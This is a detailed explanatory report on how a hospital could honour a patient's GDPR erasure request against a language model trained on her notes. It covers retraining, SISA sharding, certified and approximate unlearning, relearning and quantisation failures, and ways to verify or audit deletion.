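The CNIL accepts that most developers can claim under Article 11 of the GDPR that they cannot identify a person in the model's weights. That claim becomes harder to sustain if a patient sends the developer her notes and a test indicates that the model was trained on them, because the developer then has some evidence connecting her to the model.

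The strength of a positive result depends on the test's accuracy and how many of her notes it flags. If it flags one note, and such results are right 34 percent of the time, that does not establish that the model learned from her data, and the developer could reasonably tell her so and give her the figure. If it flags all 40 notes, with well-matched comparisons and a low false alarm rate, the developer should confirm that it probably trained the model on her notes. It should also search whatever remains of the training data for phrases from the notes, since she has already supplied the text.

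A positive result would not give her a copy of anything. The test shows only that the model predicts her notes better than it would if it had not been trained on them, and Hayes and colleagues could not extract even the texts their test had correctly flagged. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) notes that these attacks are not designed to identify which record belongs to a person. It also argues that membership reveals a confidential fact with certainty only under strict conditions, such as when the dataset covers the whole population. That argument fits a model trained on all of the hospital's patients, but not one trained only on the addiction clinic's patients.

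The test also affects whether the model counts as anonymous. The CNIL includes membership inference among the attacks that developers should try before claiming that the GDPR does not apply. In one of its examples, a model learns to recognise household appliances from energy use. If only a few homes in the data own a particular appliance, the model may be more confident about those homes, and an attacker can use that to work out which homes took part. A patient with a rare disease faces the same risk when their records are used for training.

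A negative test result doesn't show that a person's data was left out of training, because most people whose data was used also test negative. The developer can't rely on never having run a test either, because Article 11 of the GDPR requires it to demonstrate that it can't identify the person. If the question remains unresolved, the developer can truthfully say little more than the CNIL's wording for such cases, that memorisation is possible.

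## Removing a person's data from a trained model

After the hospital deletes the patient's 40 notes from its training set, it still has a model that learned from them. It can train the model again without her notes, or retrain only the part that her notes affected. It can adjust the weights using certified removal, which has a mathematical guarantee, or one of many methods that take less computing but have no guarantee. Or it can leave the weights alone and filter what users see. Each successive option gives a weaker guarantee and usually takes less computing.

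Removal is judged against the model the hospital would have trained without her notes. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, call unlearning exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one trained from scratch on the remaining data.

### Full retraining

Retraining from scratch is exact by definition and works for every type of model. The hospital needs the other patients' notes and enough computing power. It doesn't need to keep hers, so it can delete them on the day she asks. However, it can leave out only the notes it finds. If it finds 31 of her 40 notes, it will train the new model on the other nine.

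For a developer that trained a large general model on web text, one erasure request could mean repeating weeks of training on thousands of processors. Many hospitals would have far less to redo, because they fine-tune a public model on their own notes. The public model was not trained on those notes, so a hospital can still remove a patient's notes exactly by going back to that model and repeating only the fine-tuning without them.

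The hospital also has to replace whatever it made from the old model, including compressed copies, versions it trained further for particular departments, and smaller models trained to imitate the old model's output.

### Retraining one part of the model

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a long training run. To remove the patient's notes, the developer can restart from the last checkpoint before the model first saw them and continue without them. This saves the most work when the notes first appear late in the run, but developers normally shuffle their data. If 40 notes fall at random points in a run that goes through the data once, the first one comes on average 1/41 of the way in, so restarting there saves only about 2.4 percent of the work of retraining from scratch. If the 40 notes were next to each other at a random point, restarting would save about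 half on average.

Bourtoule and colleagues published the best-known way to plan for partial retraining in 2021. They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, and it works like this:

1. The developer splits the training set into shards and puts each record in only one of them. With 20 shards, the hospital would have about 50,000 patients in each.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange anything.
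3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs all 20 models and combines their answers, for example by averaging the probabilities they give to the next word.

To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard, goes back to the checkpoint saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains that shard's model from there. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so the deletion is exact.

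How much this saves depends on how the developer distributed the notes. If the hospital sorted them by patient, all 40 are in one shard and it retrains one model out of 20, which is 5 percent of the full cost. Now suppose it dropped the patient codes first, so that each note went to a random shard. A given note misses a given shard with probability 0.95, and all 40 miss it with probability 0.95^40, or about 0.13. The expected number of shards containing at least one of her notes is

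20 × (1 − 0.95^40) ≈ 17.4

Because it dropped the codes, the hospital would have to retrain about 17 of the 20 models and would lose most of the saving. It could have avoided this by sorting the notes into shards by patient before dropping the codes. A shard number shared by 50,000 patients reveals very little about any of them.

Slicing saves less computation than sharding. If there are ten slices and the developer makes the same number of passes through the data at each stage, deleting a record from a random slice takes on average 70 percent of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard. As with shards, her notes need to be in the same slice. If they are scattered randomly across the ten slices, there is a 98.5 percent probability that the first slice contains at least one of them, in which case the hospital has to retrain the whole shard.

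The time saved also shrinks when several patients request deletion. Even with notes sorted by patient, ten requests at once affect about 8 of the 20 shards, and 50 affect about 18. *IDSISA* (2026) reports that fully retraining a small image classifier took 8 to 10 hours, while SISA took about two and a half hours for one deletion. Ten deletions in sequence took SISA more than 15 hours, compared with 80 to 100 hours for ten full retrainings. But a developer that waited and retrained once for all ten requests would need only 8 to 10 hours.

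Using more shards makes each deletion faster but the combined model slightly less accurate. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), going from 5 to 200 shards on one dataset cut the time to retrain a shard from 3.4 to 0.03 seconds and lowered accuracy from 72.0 to 70.6 percent. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell from 80.7 to 78.6 percent.

These are small losses on simple classification tasks. A language model needs far more data to become fluent, and each of the hospital's 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the notes. The hospital would also have to store all 20 models and run them for every query. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says such designs are rarely practical for modern language models because they require specialised training pipelines and extra storage. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, cites this trade-off as a reason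 for interest in approximate methods. A developer also has to set up the shards before training, and *To forget is to preserve* (2026) considers it impractical to add them to an existing model. So sharding doesn't help a hospital that has already trained one model on all its notes.

### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a small, measured difference from retraining. Guo and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and its definition resembles that of differential privacy. Let M be the training procedure, D the training set and F the forget set, meaning the records to remove. Let R be the removal procedure, which receives the trained model, the data and F. Then R gives ε-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

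e^(−ε) · Pr[M(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ Pr[R(M(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D∖F) ∈ S]

where D∖F is the training set without the forget set. No result may be much more or much less likely after removal than after retraining. At ε = 0 the two distributions are the same and removal is exact. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1. If a test for traces of the patient's data gives a false alarm on 1 percent of retrained models, it can then flag at most about 1.1 percent of models after removal.

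If the hospital trained its model with a strong patient-level differential privacy guarantee, the model already meets this condition and the hospital doesn't have to do anything to it. Otherwise it needs a removal procedure, and Guo and colleagues gave one for linear models such as logistic regression. Training these models is like finding the lowest point of a bowl. Taking out some records moves the lowest point slightly, and the developer can calculate where it goes:

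w′ = w + H⁻¹g

Here w is the old list of weights and w′ the new one. The gradient g measures how strongly, and in what direction, the removed records pushed the weights, and H is a table of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the bowl for the remaining records. The calculation leaves a small error, which the developer hides by adding random noise during the original training. The errors add up over successive deletions, and the developer has to retrain once they exceed what the noise can hide.

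The procedure needs the patient's records to calculate g, and either the remaining data or a stored copy of H. For a hospital model that predicts readmission from 500 measurements, H has 250,000 entries and the update takes a moment.

For a language model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. The loss of a neural network is also not shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, so retraining from a different random start ends somewhere else, and the proof no longer bounds the error. Researchers have obtained guarantees for some smaller neural networks by adding noise during removal, which reduces accuracy. A hospital can avoid the problem by using a fixed public network to turn each note into a list of numbers and training only a linear classifier on those lists. It can then certify removal from the classifier, and the network needs no removal because it never learned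 from the notes.

Bermudez and colleagues prove that exact removal is possible for Gibbs algorithms, an idealised kind of training that picks a model at random and favours those with low loss. If Q(w) is the chance of picking the weights w before seeing any data, the chance after training is proportional to

Q(w) · exp(−[loss on F + loss on the rest] / T)

where T is a constant that controls how strongly training favours low loss. Multiplying by exp(loss on F / T) cancels the patient's contribution and leaves exactly the distribution that retraining would give. The correction uses only the forget set and the original model, so the hospital wouldn't need the other patients' notes. But it would need hers. Gibbs algorithms describe the long-run behaviour of one form of gradient descent, and developers of large models stop well before that point, so the proof doesn't cover the hospital's model.

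### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods continue training the trained model for a short time with a different objective. They do not guarantee that the data's influence is removed. Most need both the text to forget and a retain set, which is other text on which the model should keep working as before.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make a passage less likely. The process has no natural endpoint because a probability can always get smaller, and after enough steps the model may produce nonsense. Gradient difference (GradDiff) limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set, the data whose influence the model should keep.

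Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that developers use to teach chatbots which answers people prefer, and treats the text to forget as a bad answer. Let r be the probability that the current model gives the text divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. Compared with gradient ascent, each update is multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r = 1 and the factor is 1. With β = 1, once the text is a tenth as likely as before, the factor falls to about 0.18, and at a hundredth it is about 0.02, so the method slows down by itself. As *TULIP* (2026) notes, NPO turns back into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. SimNPO, a later version, doesn't need the original model for comparison.

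Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the numbers a model computes internally between reading a text and answering. At one middle layer, it pushes the numbers for the forget set towards a random direction and keeps those for the retain set where they were. When the model then processes text like the patient's notes, the later layers receive noise. This makes the knowledge harder to reach rather than removing it. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) warns more generally that methods that suppress an answer can leave a trace of the person inside the model.

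### How well the approximate methods work

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can retrain a model that has never seen some of them and use it as the standard. Each method had 27 tuning attempts, and the results were scored from 0 to 1. The privacy score is high when membership inference on the forgotten records gives similar results for the unlearned model and the retrained one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three scores, so one very low score pulls it down.

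| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retrained model scores only 0.31 for forgetting because a model can guess part of an answer about someone it has never encountered. GradDiff's 0.97 is therefore a bad result. It made the correct answers far less likely than a model that had never seen them would, and a membership test could detect this. SimNPO came closest to the retrained model, but its privacy score of 0.63 is well short of 1. Dorna and colleagues warn that combining the scores differently can produce a very different ranking.

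The benchmark closest to the hospital's case is less encouraging. In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 8,820 deidentified patient notes from published case reports, one per patient. They also trained it on six questions and answers about each note and held back two more per note. They then used four methods to try to remove the data of 5 to 25 percent of the patients.

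When the researchers chose the patients at random, the unlearning methods RMU and SimNPO kept the model useful but removed almost nothing, scoring below 0.15 out of 1 for forgetting. KL-Min, a variant of gradient ascent, scored above 0.9, but only because the model had begun repeating the same tokens, and the model's usefulness fell to about zero. GradDiff kept the model useful until the researchers tried to remove a fifth of the patients, when its usefulness collapsed too. Even when they tried to remove only 5 percent of the patients, the model's answers to factual questions after GradDiff, RMU and SimNPO still contained about 14 percent of the disease terms from those patients' records, weighted by importance.

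The models had partly lost the specific questions used in unlearning, but held-back questions about the same notes still recovered the information. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that relying on any of these methods to answer an erasure request would "create a false sense of privacy compliance".

Removing the data of patients who share a disease worked better, but it made the model less useful for other patients with that disease. As RMU and SimNPO removed more cancer patients, up to a quarter of the whole dataset, the model's usefulness score for the remaining cancer patients fell from about 0.83 to 0.37. The score for patients with other diseases stayed above 0.9. If a hospital collected removal requests from its cancer unit and unlearned those patients' data together, it could make the model worse for cancer patients who had not requested removal.

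In some ways, the experiment was a harder test of removal than the patient's request would be. The smallest forget set contained 441 people, and the training questions had made the model memorise its notes so thoroughly that it answered almost all the questions correctly. One patient among a million would probably leave a fainter trace, but that trace would also be harder to target, and the hospital would have little evidence that it had removed anything.

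### Forgetting a record and forgetting a person

All the methods above start from a list of texts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes them from entity-level unlearning, which aims to remove all of a model's information about a person. Researchers usually attempt this by collecting or writing many texts about the person and unlearning those. Entity-level unlearning is harder because a model's information about one person overlaps with its information about others. *FAME* (2025) adds a case that most benchmarks omit, in which a person wants only certain facts removed, such as her contact details.

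Removing the patient's records from the model may not remove all the data about her. Her husband's psychiatric notes describe her drinking. If the hospital retrained without her 40 notes, that would be exact unlearning of those records, but the new model could still learn about her drinking from his notes. Unlearning methods provide no way to determine whose data those sentences are. The right to erasure covers data about her wherever it is, so the hospital would also have to find the sentences in his notes and delete them, which would change his record too.

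*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called MAGE that starts from a person's name or a short description. It asks the model about the person ten times, keeps the people, works and events that come up repeatedly, and asks more about those. It then writes questions and answers from the results and passes them to a standard unlearning method, along with questions about related people that the model should still be able to answer. The person doesn't have to send the developer sensitive text, which could leak, and the developer doesn't have to check whether a submitted file contains somebody else's data.

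Li and colleagues tested MAGE on famous people with Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-weight chatbot. Combined with the unlearning method NPO, MAGE cut the score on questions about the targets from 0.68 to 0.33. Scores also fell from 0.69 to 0.40 on questions about closely related subjects and from 0.41 to 0.17 on a general trivia test. A forget set built from Wikipedia caused similar damage, so the loss probably comes from the unlearning method and from how closely the facts are connected.

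MAGE is better suited to removing data about celebrities than about patients. The model had learned much less about TOFU's invented authors than about celebrities, and MAGE missed details such as one author's gender and the parents' occupations. A model trained on deidentified records also gives MAGE no name to start from. The hospital would have to use a description such as "a beekeeper who fell off a ladder", and MAGE might then remove what the model had learned about several beekeepers.

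### When the records are missing

Some holders can't find the patient's records or no longer have them. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the data an unlearning method needs. The paper starts from a different problem, which is that organisations often process deletion requests in batches. They keep the records in the meantime, sometimes for months, and a thief could steal them. The paper's method, RELOAD, lets the holder delete the records at once and unlearn them later.

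It relies on a subtraction. The loss on the training set is the sum of the losses on its records, so the gradients add up in the same way:

gradient on forget set = gradient on all the data − gradient on the remaining data

The developer stores the first term on the right when training ends. After a request, it deletes the person's records, calculates the second term from what is left, and subtracts. This gives the direction in which those records were pulling the weights, without using the records. RELOAD then takes one step of gradient ascent in that direction, resets the weights that appear to hold most of the information about the deleted records, and trains briefly on the remaining data to repair the damage.

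After RELOAD removed a random 10 percent of the training data on an image task, the model's accuracy on the removed images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's. The closest of six other methods was 13 points away. On TOFU, RELOAD removed 1 percent of the authors from Llama-2-7B in eight minutes on one graphics processor. A statistical test found no clear difference between the result and a retrained model, with a p-value of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.05. Before unlearning, the p-value was 0.003. When the researchers removed 5 or 10 percent of the authors, the model forgot them, but the repair stage failed to restore its usefulness. RELOAD has no formal guarantee.

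Newatia and colleagues write that "we cannot unlearn from nothing". The developer must have saved the gradient at the end of training, which takes as many numbers as the model has weights, and must still have the remaining data. It must also have found the person's records in order to delete them. If it couldn't find her notes, they would still be part of the "remaining" data, and subtracting that data's gradient from the saved one would give zero, leaving nothing to unlearn. Removing a single patient's data is also difficult in practice. Her notes are about a millionth of the hospital's data, so the two gradients are almost equal and rounding errors could be larger than the difference.

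*Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to prepare for erasure requests. After training, the developer averages the model's internal representations of each person's records into a single "prototype" and stores it in a separate memory that the model uses to make predictions. To forget someone, the developer deletes their prototype and briefly retrains the model with one new sample from that person and data from everyone else. This was up to 54.8 times faster than full retraining, not counting the time to build the prototypes.

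The method doesn't use the person's original records at the time of the request, but the developer must have known which records belonged to each person when it built the memory. It must also keep an index from people to prototypes, which is effectively a linking key. A hospital that destroyed its codes before training therefore couldn't use the method. Fan and colleagues treat the prototypes themselves as sensitive data. They also warn that deleting a prototype doesn't remove what the model's weights learned, and they offer no formal guarantee.

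A developer that has only the finished weights can't use either one. The patient could send the developer her original notes, and the developer could run NPO or RMU with the notes as the forget set and public text such as Wikipedia as the retain set. The original notes contain names and dates that the deidentified copies lacked, so the developer should remove those first to avoid targeting text that wasn't in the training data. Judging by the *AMNESIA* results, this probably won't work well. The remaining options are to replace the model or filter its output.

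### Retraining as a legal remedy

Under the CNIL's test, a controller should retrain unless doing so would disproportionately restrict its own rights, especially its freedom to run a business. In practice this depends mainly on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its disclosure would do. Medical notes are among the most sensitive data and the most harmful to disclose, and a fine-tuned model is fairly cheap to retrain, so the hospital would struggle to argue that retraining is disproportionate. A company that trained a general model on the web could make that argument more easily about one forum post.

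A controller that saves up requests for periodic retraining still has to answer each one within the GDPR's limit of one month, or three with an extension. The CNIL accepts the amount of retraining as a reason for the extension if the controller tells the person. If retraining and testing take two weeks, the controller would have to start a new round at least every 11 weeks to answer every request within three months (about 13 weeks), or about every two weeks to answer within one month.

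The controller must then give users the new version and, if necessary, require them by contract to use only an up-to-date one. This works when the model runs on the hospital's own servers. If the hospital has published the weights, people it has never dealt with may keep the old copy indefinitely.

European regulators can also impose measures themselves. According to Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, these range from a fine or a temporary restriction to erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator must consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, and whether the order is proportionate, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

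In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has used the strongest of these measures. In 2021 its settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, required the company to delete the face recognition models it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental permission. The FTC acted in both cases because it considered the company's handling of the data unlawful, not because an individual had requested deletion, so a patient whose hospital used her notes lawfully shouldn't expect the same result.

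### Output filters

An output filter leaves the model unchanged and checks its text before the user sees it. It is the cheapest option and the quickest to set up. The hospital's filter can't search for the patient's name, so it would have to search for text from her notes. The hospital could store hashes of short passages from those notes, excluding stock phrases that also occur in other patients' notes, and block any answer that reproduced one of the passages.

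Such a filter stops the model from repeating her notes word for word, but not from paraphrasing them or making predictions that depend on what it learned from them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. The hospital also has to keep some trace of her notes for as long as the filter runs, so she stays on file as someone to exclude. The list of people to exclude grows with every request, and Dorna and colleagues consider a related approach, detecting sensitive queries, impractical as requests accumulate.

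Tests of a model's answers can make suppression look like removal. In Newatia and colleagues' comparison on the TOFU benchmark, a method called ECO scored highest for forgetting, at 0.99. ECO detects questions about the forgotten authors and corrupts those questions before they reach the model. It leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who ran the model without ECO would get the old answers back.

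Whether a filter can count as erasure is disputed. The EDPB accepts in *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft whose public consultation closed on 30 October, that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. If sensitive data appears in a model's output, the EDPB tells the controller to act immediately, for example with stronger filters, and to consider unlearning in the longer term. It adds that unlearning might replace filters or retraining if it could one day guarantee deletion.

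Privacy World, a blog by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, criticised this approach in July 2026. When a company relies on its legitimate interests, the law weighs them against the effect on people, and protective measures can tip the balance in the company's favour. The blog argues that filters shouldn't count as such measures, because they only keep the data out of the model's outputs while it stays in the weights. Counting them rewards the company's effort and ignores what happens to the person. The blog also objects that the EDPB borrowed its lenient treatment of sensitive data from a judgment about search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person on request, in a way that she can check, but a model developer can't do the same.

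The first argument is sound where the weights contain the patient's data, but it goes too far in saying that filters do not reduce the interference at all. Most people who might read about her would do so through the hospital's system, where a working filter makes a real difference. The comparison with search engines is also less clear-cut than the blog suggests, because removing a result from searches for someone's name is itself a kind of output filter. The page stays online, and other search terms may still lead to it. The stronger point is that a model's filter is harder to check. A person can search for her own name and see that the result has gone, but the patient would have to try every question that might bring her notes back.

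The EDPB's leniency wouldn't cover the hospital in any case, because it applies only to sensitive data that a developer collected by accident while scraping the web, and the hospital chose to train on medical notes. The hospital could use a filter to protect the patient while it prepares to retrain the model. But it would still hold a model trained on her notes, and if that model is not anonymous, the filter has not erased her data from it.

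## Checking that the removal worked and what it reveals

Suppose the hospital has run an unlearning method on its model. Before telling the patient that her notes no longer affect the model, it should check, and she or a regulator may want to check too. Checking is hard because a model that has lost her data can give the same answers as one that has only stopped producing it. Replacing the model also creates a new risk, because anyone who has the old version can compare it with the new one to look for what was removed.

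### What a check can compare

The best comparison is with models retrained without her notes. If the changed model answers questions about her as they do, and a membership test gives her notes about the same score in each, the removal worked as far as those tests can detect. But an organisation that has a retrained model can use it instead of the changed one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat a retrained model as the ideal in *PrivUn*, a benchmark for removing personal details from language models, but call retraining computationally infeasible.

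The hospital could still retrain the model once, without a few hundred randomly chosen patients, to choose an unlearning method. It would try several methods on the same patients and adopt the one that came closest to the retrained model. That would show how well the method works on average, but not whether it worked for a patient who later asks to be removed.

Otherwise the hospital has to compare the changed model with the original. The simplest way is to give both the start of her notes and see whether the changed model has stopped reproducing the rest. However, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) show in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider can pass output-only checks without removing anything.

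Membership inference is another option, but only if the test is strong enough to detect the notes in the original model. *SMS* (2025) includes this in its definition of verification, which requires the check to detect the data before unlearning and fail to detect it afterwards. Chen and colleagues tried a common test, Min-K, on personal details from Enron's company emails. Its AUC was 0.436 on the original model and 0.424 on the unlearned one, both worse than guessing. A hospital that ran this test only on the unlearned model would conclude that the removal had worked, although the original would have passed too.

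Zhou and colleagues propose running the same examples through the model before and after the removal and comparing the numbers it computes between input and answer. Their check measures whether different units respond, how far the numbers move, whether each example keeps its nearest neighbours, and whether it still resembles others of its kind. Any update changes these numbers a little, so the check also runs on similar examples that nobody asked to remove. It accepts a removal only if at least two of the four measures changed more for the forgotten examples than for the similar ones, by more than chance would explain.

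In tests on image classifiers, the check was right 98.9 percent of the time when the request covered a whole class of images or one person's face, and 94.9 percent of the time when it covered scattered images. But the scattered requests removed a tenth of the training data, while the patient's notes are about a millionth of the hospital's. Running the check also requires access to the internals of both models, which the hospital has and the patient doesn't.

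### Bringing the data back with further training

Testers can also check the removal by trying to bring the data back. If the information is gone, a little training on other text shouldn't restore it. They can't train on the forgotten text itself, because that would teach the model the information again.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested for leftover information using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any correct answers on the last fifth, beyond lucky guesses, must have come from information still in the weights. With each of three unlearning methods, the model reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

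The results were better for the random birth years of invented people, which the model had learned in fine-tuning. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept recovery below 35 percent, though RMU did not. This test is closer to the hospital's case, since its model also learned the notes in fine-tuning. But the hospital shouldn't rely on these results, because *AMNESIA* reports that new questions alone recovered facts about fine-tuned patient notes. A low recovery rate doesn't guarantee removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that their test might miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

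Also in 2024, Hu, Fu and colleagues, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made a small model unlearn ten invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then briefly trained it on questions and answers that mentioned only some of each author's books. Before this extra training, the model answered a question about one author's famous books with a made-up title, "Tensor Law". Afterwards it gave the correct title, "Le Petit Sultan", which the new training text never mentioned. In a similar test with the Harry Potter books, the model recovered the name Hermione Granger after training on passages that left it out. The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that training on unrelated web text was enough to undo unlearning, and that 100 steps usually restored the model's performance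 completely.

More recent work has mostly confirmed these findings. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent cut a 6-billion-weight model's accuracy on the forgotten material from 78.90 to 0, and relearning brought it back to 78.21. Chen and colleagues tested 19 methods on the Enron emails, assuming that the developer had found only part of the private data, like a hospital that has found 31 of the patient's 40 notes. Most methods mainly changed the model's last layers and left the middle layers nearly unchanged, so fine-tuning easily recovered the details. The team's own improved methods reached deeper layers or chose the forget set more carefully, but fine-tuning still recovered 30 to 32 percent.

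*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that training a model on new text can restore removed information even if the text covers a different subject, because similar sentence structure is enough. Hospital notes are full of sentences with the same structure, so a hospital that regularly updates its model with other patients' notes could accidentally undo an earlier removal. It would have to check the removal again after every update.

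Some unlearning methods are harder to reverse than others. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that NPO leaves a model at a point where small changes to the weights can reverse the unlearning, and that methods that avoid such points are more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had forgotten equally well and found that those unlearned with its method recovered less of what they had forgotten. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent and NPO, but not as well as full retraining.

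These comparisons are easy to misread. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can seem robust when the attacker trains it only on retained data, yet return most of the forgotten content when the attacker also has some of the forgotten data. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on part of TOFU, but its performance fell after a single pass of training on the forgotten text. Part of that fall may come from the model learning the text anew, which can only be checked by giving the same training to a model retrained without that text. A model can also resist relearning because its general abilities are damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU's accuracy on forgotten material rose by 27 percentage points after modest further training, while the models that recovered little had also lost their general abilities.

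### Storing the weights at lower precision

Forgotten text can also return without any training. Developers often store a finished model's weights with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which is called quantisation. A common method rounds each weight w to a multiple of a step Δ:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here N is the number of bits per weight and max|w| is the largest weight in the group. If the largest weight is 1, the step is about 0.008 at 8 bits and 0.125 at 4 bits. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.300 to 0.305. At 8 bits the two values round to different steps, but at 4 bits both round to 0.25, so the change disappears.

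Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter books. The methods designed to keep the model useful left it with an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to remove. Storing the model's weights at 4-bit precision raised that figure to 83 percent, while 8-bit storage made little difference. Zhang and colleagues attributed the recovery to the small weight changes that developers make during unlearning to avoid damaging the model.

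Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, published on 1 December, traced much of the problem to how weights are stored during unlearning, before they are rounded to 4 bits. Small changes spread across billions of weights should normally survive 4-bit rounding, because some weights are close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. But five of the seven public unlearning codebases they examined store the weights in a 16-bit format during unlearning when run on a single graphics processor. Near 0.5, the values in this format are about 0.004 apart, so a weight updated by 0.00001 rounds back to its old value at every step. In the two most widely used codebases, 83 to 95 percent of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights very close to zero, where 4-bit storage rounds them away.

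Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding during unlearning, so that each update is rounded up or down at random with odds that keep the average right. On news articles, a score for word-for-word recall after one kind of 4-bit storage fell from 30.2 to 0.09. In models where they stopped unlearning earlier, before it went too far, the rebound fell by 92 percent. The fix can make a model forget too much unless the developer also adjusts the size of the updates. *KUDA* (2026), an unlearning method that changes the model's internal representations, also kept most of its effect at 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit storage made the model somewhat less useful.

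The hospital should therefore run its checks on the compressed copy that doctors will use, as well as on the full-precision model.

### Why the final weights cannot prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a regulator can't confirm that the data was removed by examining the new weights, because different training sets can lead to the same weights.

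Training moves the weights in steps, and each step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples. Many different batches can have nearly the same average. Suppose the patient's notes were in 40 of the batches. For each one, the hospital could search for a batch of other patients' notes that would have moved the weights almost identically. It could then write a training record that lists the substitutes and describes a run that never used her notes but ended at the weights the hospital already has. The hospital could claim to have removed her data even though the model had not changed. Thudi and colleagues showed that such substitutions are possible for standard models and datasets, within a small error at each step.

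"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is a property of the procedure and can't be verified by examining the resulting model. An organisation can only show that it ran a procedure that removes data, and it needs outsiders to confirm that it did.

*The Measure of Deception* (2025) limits how far this argument goes. It proves that the set of data points that reproduce a given update to within an error ε shrinks at least as fast as

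ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the data can vary without much effect on the update. If d − r is 100, halving the allowed error cuts the bound by a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion. Under a mild assumption about the data, a random draw will almost never produce a substitute, so a close match is a sign that someone went looking for one.

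This also answers the defence that the model can't contain the patient's data if other people's notes could have produced it. The hospital would have chosen the substitute notes to reproduce the effect of her notes, and an honest training run without hers would almost never have picked them.

### Logs, cryptographic proofs and audits

The simplest way to check is to log the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, with the batches and settings used in between, and an auditor reruns some of the steps to see whether they lead from one copy to the next. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the auditor has to tolerate small errors, and a log forged by substituting other data can fit within that tolerance. The auditor also needs to see the patients' notes, even though the audit is meant to protect the patients.

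Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this because they let someone confirm that a computation was correct without seeing its inputs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes a system with three kinds of proof. The first, made before any request arrives, shows that the developer trained the model as it said. The second shows that the developer carried out the unlearning, and the third shows that a particular record is no longer in the dataset. The paper also describes running the unlearning inside a protected part of a processor instead, so that the auditor relies on the hardware. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two published ways of forging substitute batches.

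None of these proofs shows that the hospital found all 40 of the patient's notes. An auditor would also have to check the search by comparing the training set with the original care records.

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides checks into those that test a model's behaviour and those that examine its parameters, and expects users and auditors to be able to run them independently. For a hospital, the most practical audit is probably to have an outsider watch it retrain the model on a dataset the hospital has already searched.

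### What a deletion reveals about the person who asked

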